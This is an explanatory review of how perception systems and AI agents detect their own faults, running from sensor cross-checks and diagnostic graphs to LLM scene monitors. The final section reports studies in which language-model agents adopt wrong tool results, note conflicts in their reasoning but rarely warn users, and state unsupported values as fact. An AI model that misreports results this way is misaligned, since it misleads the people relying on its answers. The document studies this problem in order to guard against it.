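Engineers can also compare a sensor's readings with a map. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) describes a car that calculates its position from satellite signals and, separately, by matching its lidar scans against a detailed stored map. It also estimates its own movement from successive camera images and from measured accelerations. Suppose the map-matched position jumps ten metres sideways between two scans while the accelerations show steady driving. One of the two must be wrong, because a car cannot move that far sideways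 so quickly without a large acceleration. The map can also be wrong. If a road crew has moved a barrier since the survey, an accurate scan will no longer match the map.

A check can also compare a module's output with the module's own input. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) does this for a model that predicts the position, size and heading of another vehicle before a crash. The method calculates which radar reflections the predicted vehicle would produce and measures how far they lie from those the radar received. A predicted car without matching reflections is suspicious even if no other sensor covers the spot. But the method assumes that the radar data is correct, so a car that does not exist can pass if a false echo fits it.

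### Two sources, then three

A car's camera might show an empty road while its radar reports an obstacle 40 metres ahead. The camera may have missed a stopped car, or the radar may have picked up an echo from a metal sign. Either mistake would make the two sensors disagree, so the disagreement shows that one of them is wrong but not which one.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point and suggests an optional remedy, in which a model predicts the current scene from earlier scenes and the car's motion. If the camera data differ from the prediction much more than the radar data do, the camera is probably at fault. The prediction serves as a third source, but it isn't fully independent, because it is based on earlier data from the same two sensors.

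Three sources, A, B and C, allow three comparisons. The table shows the results, assuming that correct sources always agree and a wrong source never agrees with a correct one.

| Wrong sources | A with B | A with C | B with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| B | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| C | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A and B, with different errors | Fail | Fail | Fail |
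| A and B, with the same error | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| All three, with the same error | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If at most one source is wrong, only the top four rows can occur. Each has a different pattern, so the pattern shows which source, if any, is wrong. The wrong source is the one in both failed comparisons.

The guarantee no longer holds if two sources can be wrong. Three failed comparisons show that at least two sources are wrong, but not which ones. When A and B share the same error, the comparisons give the same results as when only C is wrong, so a system that follows the majority discards its only correct source.

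Real comparisons also need a tolerance, which can produce patterns that are not in the table. If three sensors place an obstacle at 40, 42 and 44 metres and the tolerance is 2.5 metres, only the comparison between the outer two fails. Under the table's assumptions, no single wrong source would produce this pattern, so the sensible verdict is "undecided".

### The smallest explanation

When sources A and B agree and C differs, concluding that C is wrong means preferring an explanation with one fault to an explanation with two. *Consistency-based diagnosis* generalizes this reasoning. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) starts from a description of how each component behaves when it works, and needs no list of how components can fail. If the observations contradict the assumption that every component works, a diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure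 would remove the contradiction.

de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, demonstrate the idea on a small circuit. Multipliers 1, 2 and 3 each receive the numbers 2 and 3, so each should output 6. Adder 1 sums the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and adder 2 sums those of multipliers 2 and 3. Both sums should be 12, but adder 1 outputs 10.

At least one of adder 1, multiplier 1 and multiplier 2 must therefore be faulty. A set of components that cannot all be working is called a *conflict*. Adder 2's output of 12 looks correct, but it leads to a second conflict. If adder 1 and multiplier 1 work, adder 1's output of 10 means that multiplier 2 produced 4. Adder 2 should then have given 4 + 6 = 10, but it gave 12, so at least one of adder 1, multiplier 1, adder 2 and multiplier 3 is faulty.

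A diagnosis has to contain at least one component from every conflict. Four minimal sets do so:

- adder 1
- multiplier 1
- multiplier 2 and adder 2
- multiplier 2 and multiplier 3

"Minimal" here means that every member of the set is necessary, so a pair can qualify even when a single component also does. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly these minimal sets. His published algorithm could miss some of them, and Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson fixed this error in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*.

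To narrow the list, de Kleer and Williams calculate which measurement would, on average, lead to the faulty components soonest. In this circuit, that is the output of multiplier 1. A value of 4 would show that this multiplier is faulty, while a value of 6 would make adder 1 the main suspect.

The same method applies to the three sources. If C disagrees with both A and B, the conflicts are {A, C} and {B, C}, and the minimal diagnoses are C alone or A and B together. Both are logically possible, but C alone is more probable. If each source is wrong in one reading in 100, independently of the others, A and B are both wrong in only about one in 10,000, and their errors would also have to match. This preference for the smaller diagnosis depends on the assumption that the errors are independent.

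### Diagnostic graphs

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) extends this kind of reasoning to systems such as self-driving cars, which have many modules that can each be wrong in several ways. Its basic unit is the *failure mode*, a specific way a module or its output can be wrong, such as "the camera detector missed an obstacle". Each test covers certain failure modes, and the list of all pass/fail results at one moment is the *syndrome*.

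A *diagnostic graph* connects each test to the failure modes it covers. It can also include known relations between failure modes, for example that a detector has failed if its output is wrong. Identification means using the syndrome to infer which failure modes are active. The simplest algorithm searches for the smallest set of active failure modes that fits the syndrome and the known relations.

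Whether the search finds the true faults depends on how much redundancy the tests provide. A diagnostic graph is *k-diagnosable* if every syndrome allows correct identification of all active failure modes, provided that no more than *k* are active. Write syndrome(*F*) for the set of all syndromes that a set *F* of active failure modes can produce. The graph is *k*-diagnosable if and only if

syndrome(*F*₁) ∩ syndrome(*F*₂) = ∅

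for any two different sets *F*₁ and *F*₂ with at most *k* members each. In other words, no syndrome may have two explanations of that size. Three sources compared in pairs are 1-diagnosable, because the top four rows of the table all differ. They are not 2-diagnosable, because an error in C can look the same as a shared error in A and B.

With *N* failure modes, there is an upper bound:

*k* ≤ (*N* − 1) / 2.

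The bound assumes that each test covers exactly two failure modes, and that the test passes if neither is active and fails if exactly one is. If both are active, the test may pass or fail.

Suppose there were only 2*k* failure modes, split into two halves of *k*. If one half is active, every test between the halves fails, while all the tests within each half can pass. The same results can occur if the other half is active instead, so the tests can't show which half it is. Locating one wrong source therefore takes at least three sources, and locating two takes at least five.

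Five sources are not always enough, because each one also needs enough tests. The 2020 paper by Antonante and colleagues gives an example from older research on computers that test one another. Five computers form a ring in which each tests only the next, and a faulty computer's verdicts are unreliable. If only computer 1 is faulty, computer 5 reports it. If computers 1 and 2 are both faulty, computer 1 may wrongly approve computer 2, and computer 2 may correctly approve computer 3. Computer 5's report is then the only sign of a fault, just as it can be when only computer 1 is faulty, so the ring can reliably locate one fault but not two.

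### A trial on driving software

Antonante and colleagues tested their method in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The simulated car had separate obstacle detectors for lidar, camera and radar, and a fourth module merged their results. The researchers compared all six pairs of these four outputs, looking for missed or invented obstacles, positions that differed by at least 2.5 metres, and different labels for the same obstacle. This gave 18 tests, which ran every 0.3 seconds and ignored obstacles outside the area that both sources covered.

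The test for missed obstacles compares the number of obstacles in two outputs. If the camera detector misses a pedestrian and falsely detects one somewhere else, the numbers match and the test passes. The position test would probably catch that case, so it is worth running both.

The ten scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, an overturned truck, and two turkeys walking into the road, with variations in weather and time of day. The researchers collected 1,650 syndromes from these scenarios and set aside 165 for the final test.

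They compared several ways of interpreting a syndrome. Besides searching for the smallest set of faults, they used a *factor graph*, a probabilistic model that learns from examples how common each fault is and how reliable each test is, and then searches for the most probable set of faults. They also trained neural networks and tested two simple baselines. The first baseline marked everything covered by a failed test as faulty. The second used a fixed ranking of sources, from most to least reliable (radar, merged output, lidar, camera), and marked only the lower-ranked source in each failed comparison.

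| Method | Identification: outputs | Identification: modules | Identification: overall | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Smallest set of faults | 93.7% | 83.2% | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Fixed ranking | 94.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Everything in a failed test | 89.1% | 72.1% | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The factor graph was best at identifying wrong outputs, which is what matters while driving. But it beat a fixed ranking by only about two percentage points, and the ranking was better at identifying faulty modules. Accuracy also makes every method here look better than it is, because most failure modes are inactive most of the time and a correct "no fault" counts as a success. The factor graph's *recall*, the share of active failures that it found, was only 67%.

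The simple methods are better than the factor graph at detecting faults because they raise an alarm as soon as one test fails, whereas the factor graph can classify a failed test as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues conclude that a simple method is enough for detection and recommend the factor graph for identification. Both are fast enough to use together. The factor graph took 0.8 milliseconds on average, and all the methods stayed below 5 milliseconds except one neural network, which needed about 20.

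The researchers also calculated that the system's graph is 3-diagnosable if the tests meet the assumptions about passing and failing described above. In practice, this guarantee covers only one faulty detector at a time. A camera detector that misses an obstacle counts as two active failure modes, one for the module and one for its output. If the lidar detector also misses the obstacle, four failure modes are active, which exceeds the limit of three. If a test can pass even when only one of its two sources is wrong, *k* drops from three to zero.

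In another scenario, not used in training, a deer crossed the road. The factor graph raised its first alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at about 30 km/h and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten repetitions in varying light and weather, the average warning time was 7.5 seconds, with no false alarms.

At the first alarm, the deer was still outside the lidar's field of view, so only the radar and the camera could be compared directly. The factor graph correctly marked the camera detector as faulty. A mismatch between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, so the choice probably depended on the failure rates learned in training and on comparisons with the merged output.

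### Work since 2022

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) considers what to do once a fault has been identified. It points out that perception errors are too frequent for a car to take emergency action at each one. Its method uses the identified fault to construct an alternative scene. For example, if the camera missed an obstacle that the radar detected, the alternative scene contains the obstacle. The method raises an alarm only if the planned route is much riskier in the alternative scene. On 100 simulated failures, its F1 score was twice that of the best earlier method. The alternative scene is useful only if at least one module has produced the correct result.

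Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) object in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* that diagnostic graphs rely on redundant sensors, which can be costly. They replace the extra sensors with a model that predicts how reliability tests would turn out under each possible fault. The robot then moves so that these predictions differ between faults.

For example, a spacecraft's camera may find few recognisable points on an asteroid because the camera is damaged or because the surface in view is smooth. Turning the camera towards an area with known landmarks can distinguish between these explanations. De Kleer and Williams likewise chose the next measurement on a circuit to distinguish between possible explanations. Han and colleagues demonstrate their approach in a simulated exploration mission, but they assume only one fault occurs at a time.

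Testing such methods requires data with known faults. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, provide software with 94 routines that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data and label every affected frame. They have not yet calibrated the severity of these faults against damaged sensors. In their survey of earlier work, they also note that systems which merge sensor data can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. The car keeps driving, but the fault remains and leaves less redundancy if another occurs.

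### When sources fail together

In the deer scenario, a majority vote would have wrongly removed the deer from the car's picture of the road, because the radar located it but the camera and lidar detectors both missed it. Both detectors probably missed it because they are neural networks that learned from examples, and deer are rare in recordings of traffic, whereas a radar echo does not depend on recognising the animal.

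A few metres later, the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar detectors both showed an empty road, so every relevant test passed, and the alarm stopped until the deer came back into the radar's view. Antonante and colleagues suggest adding the knowledge that an obstacle is unlikely to disappear just because it leaves a sensor's field of view.

Their probabilistic model handles such cases badly for a more basic reason. Suppose a comparison detects an error in source 1 with probability *d*₁ and an error in source 2 with probability *d*₂. If both sources are wrong, the model calculates

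P(pass) = (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂).

With both probabilities at 90%, the model gives a 1% chance of a pass, but a pass is almost certain if both detectors miss the same deer. Under the model, agreement therefore counts as strong evidence that both sources are right, even when a shared cause has led them to the same error.

A shared cause of error can make sensors much more likely to be wrong at the same time. If three sensors are each wrong in 1% of readings, independently, at least two are wrong in about 0.03% of readings. If fog also blinds two of them together in 0.2% of readings, the figure rises to about 0.23%, almost eight times as high. Making each sensor more reliable in clear weather could not bring it below 0.2%.

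Possenti and colleagues list further causes that undermine the assumption of independence, including software delays, calibration errors, and combinations such as a cracked lens and condensation. Some of these causes produce no disagreement between sensors. Suppose a clock fault delays all of a car's sensors by half a second. An oncoming car approaching at 25 metres a second then appears 12.5 metres farther away than it is, but the sensors all agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

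*Diverse redundancy*, which means using sources that fail for different reasons, makes it less likely that several sources will agree on the same error. For example, a car might have two satellite receivers and a system that matches lidar scans to a map. Near tall buildings, both receivers may pick up the same reflected signals, agree on the same wrong position, and outvote the lidar system. A third receiver would only add to the false majority. An inertial sensor is more useful because it does not depend on satellites and can show whether the car moved to the position the receivers report.

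Engineers can also include the shared cause in the diagnosis. Reiter's notation can express that one fault produces another, and diagnostic graphs allow similar relations. If engineers list reflected satellite signals as a separate possible fault, that one fault explains both receivers' errors. The disagreement then has two explanations with a single root cause each, reflected signals or a fault in the map matching, so the receivers no longer have an advantage because there are two of them. Engineers need other evidence, such as the inertial data, to decide between the explanations.

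Sources can be less independent than they appear on a diagram. In the positioning system that Antonante and colleagues described in 2020, the map matching and one of the movement estimates use the same lidar, so a single damaged sensor can corrupt both. Apollo's merged output likewise depends on the three detectors that the tests compare it with. Even when sources share no parts, an attacker can defeat the comparison by falsifying several of them so that they agree.

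## Whether a scene makes sense in its context

A Tesla once drove behind a truck that was carrying traffic lights, and the car's display showed a stream of them passing through the car. The system detected the lights correctly but treated unpowered cargo as live signals. Comparing sensors would not have exposed this error, because a second camera or a lidar would also have found real objects there. Elhafsi and colleagues call this a *semantic anomaly*, an unusual combination of familiar things that misleads a system even though it recognises each one.

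A check for such errors has to test relations between objects. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, define a scene as anomalous if at least one pair of objects in it has a relation *R* outside the set *C* of expected relations:

*R*(object 1, object 2) ∉ *C*.

Trucks and traffic lights are both common on roads, but "carried on" is not an expected relation between them. The difficulty is obtaining *C*. Engineers can write it down, a program can learn it from pictures, or a language model can supply it from general knowledge.

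### What a room should contain

Bouguerra, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2008), in *Monitoring the Execution of Robot Plans Using Semantic Knowledge*, took the first approach with indoor robots. A robot that drives to the kitchen normally relies on its position estimate, which can be wrong about which room it is in. The robot can also check its location against a written description of room types. If a kitchen should contain an oven, failing to see one is evidence that the robot is not in a kitchen.

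In logical form, the description is

kitchen(*x*) → there is a *y* such that oven(*y*) and in(*y*, *x*).

If the robot sees an oven, the expectation holds. If it has searched the whole room and found none, its belief contradicts the description and the check fails. If it hasn't seen an oven but a cupboard door blocks part of its view, the result is undecided. This version assumes reliable sensing, so the check raises a false alarm if the robot overlooks an oven.

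The probabilistic version allows for a missed detection. As an illustration, suppose the robot is 90% sure that it is in the kitchen, and the only alternative is a living room without an oven. Suppose also that 95% of kitchens have an oven, and that the robot detects 80% of the ovens in front of it and never reports one that isn't there. In a kitchen, it will see no oven if there is none (5%) or if it misses the one there is (95% × 20% = 19%), which makes 24%. In the living room, it will certainly see none. Bayes' rule then gives

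P(kitchen | no oven seen) = (0.9 × 0.24) / (0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.68.

The robot's confidence that it is in a kitchen falls from 90% to 68%, so failing to find an oven is evidence against a kitchen but does not rule it out. If a second look also found no oven, confidence would fall to 44%, provided the two looks had independent chances of missing it. A second look from the same spot would add little if the same cupboard door blocked the view. If the detector found only half of all ovens, the robot would still be 83% confident after the first look.

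Both versions need somebody to describe every type of room. That is feasible for a house, but a road has far more possible combinations of objects.

### Context learned from pictures

A stop sign often stands near a stop line or a pedestrian crossing, while a speed limit sign rarely does. If a vision system mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the surroundings can reveal the error. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained a system to detect such mismatches without hand-written rules.

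Their system starts with the regions of an image that an object detector marks as possible objects. A second network connects each region with all the others and with the whole image to capture how it relates to other regions of the same object, to other objects, to the background and to the scene. The result is a *context profile*, a list of numbers that describes the region's appearance and the influence of its surroundings.

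For each class of object, the researchers then trained a separate *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder accurately reconstructs only profiles similar to those it was trained on. When the detector labels a region "speed limit sign", the system passes the region's profile to the autoencoder for speed limit signs. If the region is really a stop sign at a junction, the reconstruction error should be large, and the label fails the check.

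The researchers tested this on images they had altered so that the detector mislabelled an object, missed one, or detected one that wasn't there. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen wrong case a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 0.5. ROC-AUC was above 0.95 in nine of the twelve tests, and the lowest was 0.87.

Context explains only part of these results, since autoencoders that received only the features of the region itself already scored between 0.81 and 0.98. The explicit links to the surroundings mattered most when false alarms had to be rare. With false alarms on 0.1% of correct regions, the full system caught 54% of 1,000 altered stop signs, compared with 33% without the links. With false alarms on 10% of correct regions, the figures were 93% and 91%. The detector proposes hundreds of regions per image,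 so even a 0.1% rate would produce about one false alarm every three images if each had 300 regions.

The system can also flag an object that the detector identified correctly. In one image, the detector misidentified a horse, and the system flagged a person as well, because the person no longer fitted the surroundings.

*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a check that needs only an object detector's output, so it isn't limited to one kind of detector. The check turns each image into a sentence in which each word gives one object's class and its position on a three-by-three grid. It then hides each object in turn, and a language model trained on such sentences predicts the hidden object from the rest. The image's score is the lowest probability that the model gives to any detected object. In one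 test image, an attack made the detector label a peacock as a boat, and the check caught it because a boat did not fit with the other objects.

The ROC-AUC was above 0.72 in most tests, and between 0.84 and 0.90 for mislabelled or invented objects. For overlooked objects, it fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing, on a dataset whose images contain 7.7 objects on average. Removing one object from a crowded street scene hardly changes the context provided by the others.

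The check also misses errors that fit the context, such as a bus read as a car. Yin and colleagues argue that these errors tend to do less harm, since a vehicle that mistakes a bus for a car will still avoid it. That is often true, but a red light read as green also fits the context of a junction, and an attacker can choose an error that fits.

In all these tests the detector's output was wrong, whereas the traffic lights on the truck were real. A co-occurrence check may flag both cases without distinguishing them, although they call for different responses. A car should discard a false detection, but it should keep the truck's cargo in its picture of the road and ignore only the signals.

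### A language model as judge

A model that learns context from images is limited to the classes and combinations in its training images. Language models learn from text about a much wider range of situations, so Elhafsi and colleagues used one, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, as a monitor for a simulated car. That model is now several generations old.

An object detector searched each camera image for matches to a prepared list of phrases, which combined objects with places such as "on the bridge" or "near the road". A program inserted the matching phrases into a prompt that gave the language model the role of the car's fault monitor. For each object, the model had to answer whether it is common to see while driving, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely in its presence, and whether it could cause unsafe manoeuvres. The model then classified each object, and finally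 the whole scene, as normal or anomalous. The prompt included a worked example of a pedestrian with a bright green balloon that a car might mistake for a green light.

The researchers compared the language model with two other monitors. One measured the object detector's uncertainty, and the other measured how much an image differed from images of ordinary driving.

| Monitor | Billboard stop signs caught | Traffic lights on trucks caught | Strange objects caught | False alarms |
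|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
| Detector's uncertainty | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |
| Distance from ordinary images | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |

The way the researchers counted makes a high catch rate easier to reach. They counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view, but they counted false alarms frame by frame. In drives that included an anomaly, the language model raised false alarms on 12% of ordinary frames. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 12% of frames would catch 47% of anomalies that stayed in view for five frames. The language model did far better, catching 92% overall, but that figure does not measure how well it does on a single image. Ronecker and colleagues counted frame by frame and found a much lower catch rate, even for the newer GPT-4o.

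At ordinary traffic lights, the language model raised an alarm on 46% of frames. Many of its errors came from the object detector, which sometimes reported things "on a billboard" where there was no billboard. When given perfect descriptions from the simulator, the model caught all 50 anomalies, and its false alarm rate fell from 22% to 8%.

The model never saw the image, so it could not correct bad descriptions. It flagged only 9% of the detector's own mistakes, while the uncertainty monitor, set to a similar false-alarm rate, caught 80%, so the two are worth running together. Even accurate phrases could mislead the model. It concluded from "house on the sidewalk" that a house was standing on the pavement and blocking the way.

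### Judging the image itself

A monitor can check an image directly, without first describing it in words. Ronecker and colleagues do this with little computation by comparing the *embeddings* of an image with those of stored driving images. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar content gets similar numbers. The basic version compares 256 patches of each image separately. A second version first separates the objects and averages the embeddings within each one.

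This object-based version caught 54% of the traffic lights on trucks, compared with 30% for GPT-4o, but raised nearly three times as many false alarms. It caught only 17% of the billboard stop signs. The patch version sometimes flagged the truck but not the traffic lights on it, because the truck was a Tesla Cybertruck and the stored drives contained no Cybertrucks. Such an alarm flags the right scene for the wrong reason, and would probably disappear once somebody added an ordinary drive behind a Cybertruck to the stored drives.

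*Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Stricker and Rambach, 2026) explains why embeddings of whole images have trouble with context. The same runner is normal on a track but anomalous on a motorway. If a network gives both images the same embedding, any detector that uses only the embedding must classify them the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

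The proof requires identical embeddings, which two different photographs will rarely have, so how much it matters in practice depends on how close real embeddings are. The measurements suggest they are close. On 1,026 real photographs, a detector based on CLIP, a widely used model that links images and text, had a ROC-AUC of only 0.41. The researchers' own system, which represents the subject, its surroundings and the whole scene separately, reached 0.80. The next best, a small general-purpose vision-language model (which takes both images and text as input), reached 0.73 without any training for the task.

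Brusnicki and colleagues found that such a model gives unreliable answers when simply asked whether a traffic scene is anomalous. In their method, the model first describes four aspects of the image separately: the road, the signs and signals, everything that can move, and the weather and light. It then judges the image together with these descriptions. With this method, the share of anomalies caught rose by about 18.5 percentage points, but each image took five queries instead of one.

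To avoid the extra queries, the researchers used the method to label about 10,000 real driving images and trained a smaller model on the results. The smaller model caught 90.8% of anomalies and was right on 93.8% of a balanced test set, which implies false alarms on about 3% of normal images. A model proposed the test labels before people corrected them, so the score may partly reflect agreement with that model.

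These judges may also fail at a more basic step, recognizing the objects in the scene. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, tested 18 vision-language models and found that they often miss objects in unexpected places and report absent objects that would fit the scene. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) likewise finds that surroundings help such models identify objects that belong there but distract them from objects that do not. A judge with this bias may miss the traffic lights on the truck because they are out of place there.

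### What judges add to written rules, and what they cost

A rule that a car should ignore traffic lights on moving vehicles would handle the truck case every time, but somebody has to think of the rule first. A language model can flag a combination that no engineer foresaw. In Elhafsi and colleagues' experiments, however, the model was still limited because the object detector could report only phrases from the prepared list.

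One drawback of the language model is that its verdicts are not always repeatable. It once classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal because the car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs", and once raised an alarm about an ordinary building by the road. In both cases, listing the same objects in a different order reversed the verdict. A written rule about which objects are present would not depend on their order.

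When a rule fails, you can also see which fact broke it, whereas a model's explanation may have little to do with its verdict. Elhafsi and colleagues noticed that the explanations often closely followed the examples in the prompt instead of analysing the scene. When they removed the examples, the answers became more original but less relevant to the task.

Speed is also a problem. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, started with a vision-language model that needed about 25 seconds per frame, in which a car at 100 km/h travels almost 700 metres. They stored the model's weights in a compact four-bit format and computed attention, the step in which the model relates parts of its input to one another, more efficiently. This cut the time to half a second, in which the car travels 14 metres. To save more time, they had the model answer only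 "Anomaly" or "Normal", without an explanation.

Compression can also make the model miss anomalies. With another four-bit format, the model remained competitive on still images but caught only 10.6% of anomalies on video, a failure that a team testing only on stills would have missed before installing it. If a language model wrote explicit rules in advance, the car would not have to rely on the model's slow, changing verdicts while driving.

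### Unusual is not the same as wrong

Faster and more consistent judges would still face the objection that an odd scene need not lead to an error. For example, in an experiment by Elhafsi and colleagues, a simulated robot arm had to put blocks of one colour into bowls of another. In 250 trials, the table also held an object that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head next to purple blocks. In another 250, the extra object was unrelated, such as a honey dipper. The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the unrelated objects, which is close to human judgement.

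But its alarms did not predict when the robot would fail. With a lookalike on the table, the model had raised an alarm in 83% of the 136 trials where the robot failed and in 90% of the 114 where it succeeded. The model could identify what might confuse a robot in general, but not what confused this one, which failed about 30% of the time even with no extra object on the table.

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) therefore separate whether a scene is unusual from whether it matters. A fast comparison of embeddings runs 20 times a second on the robot's own computer and flags whatever differs from earlier experience. When something is flagged, a slower language model decides whether the robot has to change its plan, while the robot keeps safe options open. For a delivery drone, burning debris on the landing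 site matters, but many other unfamiliar sights do not. The weakness is that the language model never judges a scene that the fast comparison accepts, so a stop sign on a billboard would go unchecked if it looked familiar enough.

In the most recent work, the verdict depends on what the vehicle does. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, point out that a car can respond to the same odd scene correctly, for example by continuing past a picture of a stop sign, or incorrectly, by braking for it. Their monitor shows a vision-language model a few seconds of video from before the decisive moment and asks whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. A fixed rule then compares the answer with what the car did. The rule treats continuing and slowing down as equivalent, so a car that slows for a billboard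 without stopping still passes.

On 235 computer-generated clips, this monitor was right 83.0% of the time, versus 74.5% for the same model judging the video in one step. It caught 77% of the wrong actions, up from 54%, but false alarms rose from 7% to 12%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the same clips to choose the prompt from more than 30 wordings, and none of the clips shows real driving.

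The model correctly compared the expected action with the actual one in 180 of 181 cases where the expectation was acceptable. Working out what to do in an odd scene was harder. In a variant where people marked the decisive moment by hand, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard in an unusual form, such as a pressurized fire hose lying across the lane. That variant took a median of 47 seconds per clip, so it can review a drive afterwards but cannot yet prevent the mistake.

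## Checking what tools return to a language-model agent

A language-model agent gets most of its information about the world from tools. It searches the web, queries databases, and runs programs, then bases its answers on the results. Many of these tools are *APIs*, interfaces through which one program requests data from another. If a request fails with an error message, the agent has a sign that something went wrong. A *silent fault* is a wrong result that is well formed and comes without an error message.

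### A wrong number that looks right

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) found that the gene database of the NCBI, a US government centre for biological data, can report success while returning the wrong count. To count only human genes, a program has to add a species tag to the search text. An agent with slightly wrong documentation might instead send a separate filter, "organism=human". The database has no such filter, so it ignores the filter and counts the matching genes of every species. It returns 37,885, whereas the same search with the correct species tag returns 1,567.

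This result passes a format check because it is a whole number, and a range check because a gene database can easily hold that many records. Sending the request again returns the same number. The agent then tells the user that 37,885 human genes match, which is 24 times too many, and the error carries into any later step that uses the count.

Dip and colleagues sent flawed requests to 15 public research APIs to see which would answer without returning an error. They could not run two of the three tests on one of the APIs.

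| Mistake in the request | What the faulty APIs do | How many do it |
|---|---|---|
| A filter with the wrong name | Ignore the filter and count everything | 10 of 15 |
| A typo in the value of a valid filter, such as a bad date | Ignore the filter and count everything | 3 of 14 |
| More records per page than the API allows | Return fewer records than requested | 6 of 14 |

Eleven of the 15 APIs had at least one of these faults. When filters were misnamed, the counts were 2 to 691 times too large. The largest error came from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. The researchers chose the mistakes themselves, so the table shows which mistakes these APIs let through, not how often agents make them.

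### What agents do without a check

An agent could catch a wrong result by comparing it with what it already knows. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested this with 14 language models and three tools. They rewrote web search results to contain a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. A second language model, called a *sub-agent*, gave the agent a summary with one false main claim. The researchers also multiplied or divided the output of an arithmetic program by a factor of up to two, and reversed its sign in half the problems.

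| Tool | Agent adopted the wrong content | Agent adopted it although the model could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program for arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The right-hand column is the fairer measure, since people give agents search tools to find answers the model can't supply from memory. Even there, trusting a search over memory can be sensible because facts change, but that doesn't justify every switch. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving the altered results. When the researchers inserted an answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor, agents still adopted it 12.6% of the time.

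The same wrong content can have very different effects depending on where it comes from. In six of the models, agents adopted 40.2% of the wrong arithmetic results when they came from a tool, but only 1.8% when they came from the user. The agents also had different tools available in the two situations, so the gap may not be due only to trust in tools.

Some agents noticed the problem but still passed on the wrong result. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the arithmetic runs where these models gave the wrong number, one mentioned a conflict in 88% of runs and the other in 96%, and they wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64%, respectively. Across search and arithmetic, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained the wrong content.

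*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice a fault partway through a longer task, such as booking travel or managing files. Six models worked on 24 tasks in 1,920 trials. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool. Others changed the content of a result, such as by shifting a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

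That last figure makes the 58.8% less impressive. If agents would have complained about 26.8% of results regardless, the share of wrong values they really detected is

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 44%.

Kraishan judged detection by what the agent wrote next, so an agent that noticed a fault and kept quiet counted as having missed it.

More deliberation did not help in these trials. *Reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before acting, detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family. When Kraishan told two models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, their detection rate for wrong values hardly changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%.

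*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examines what agents tell users when tools fail. Four agents worked with real files and databases while the researchers made tools fail in nine ways. Of 2,100 runs set up to include a fault, between 6% and 26%, depending on the model, ended in a *confident fabrication*, a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact.

The rate was highest, at 38.3%, for faults that returned only part of the data. In one case, the agent had to calculate a company's total revenue, but the tool returned only half the rows. The agent reported their sum, 32,000, when the true total was 48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, since the agent invented nothing and added correctly, but the user still receives a wrong total with no hint that rows are missing.

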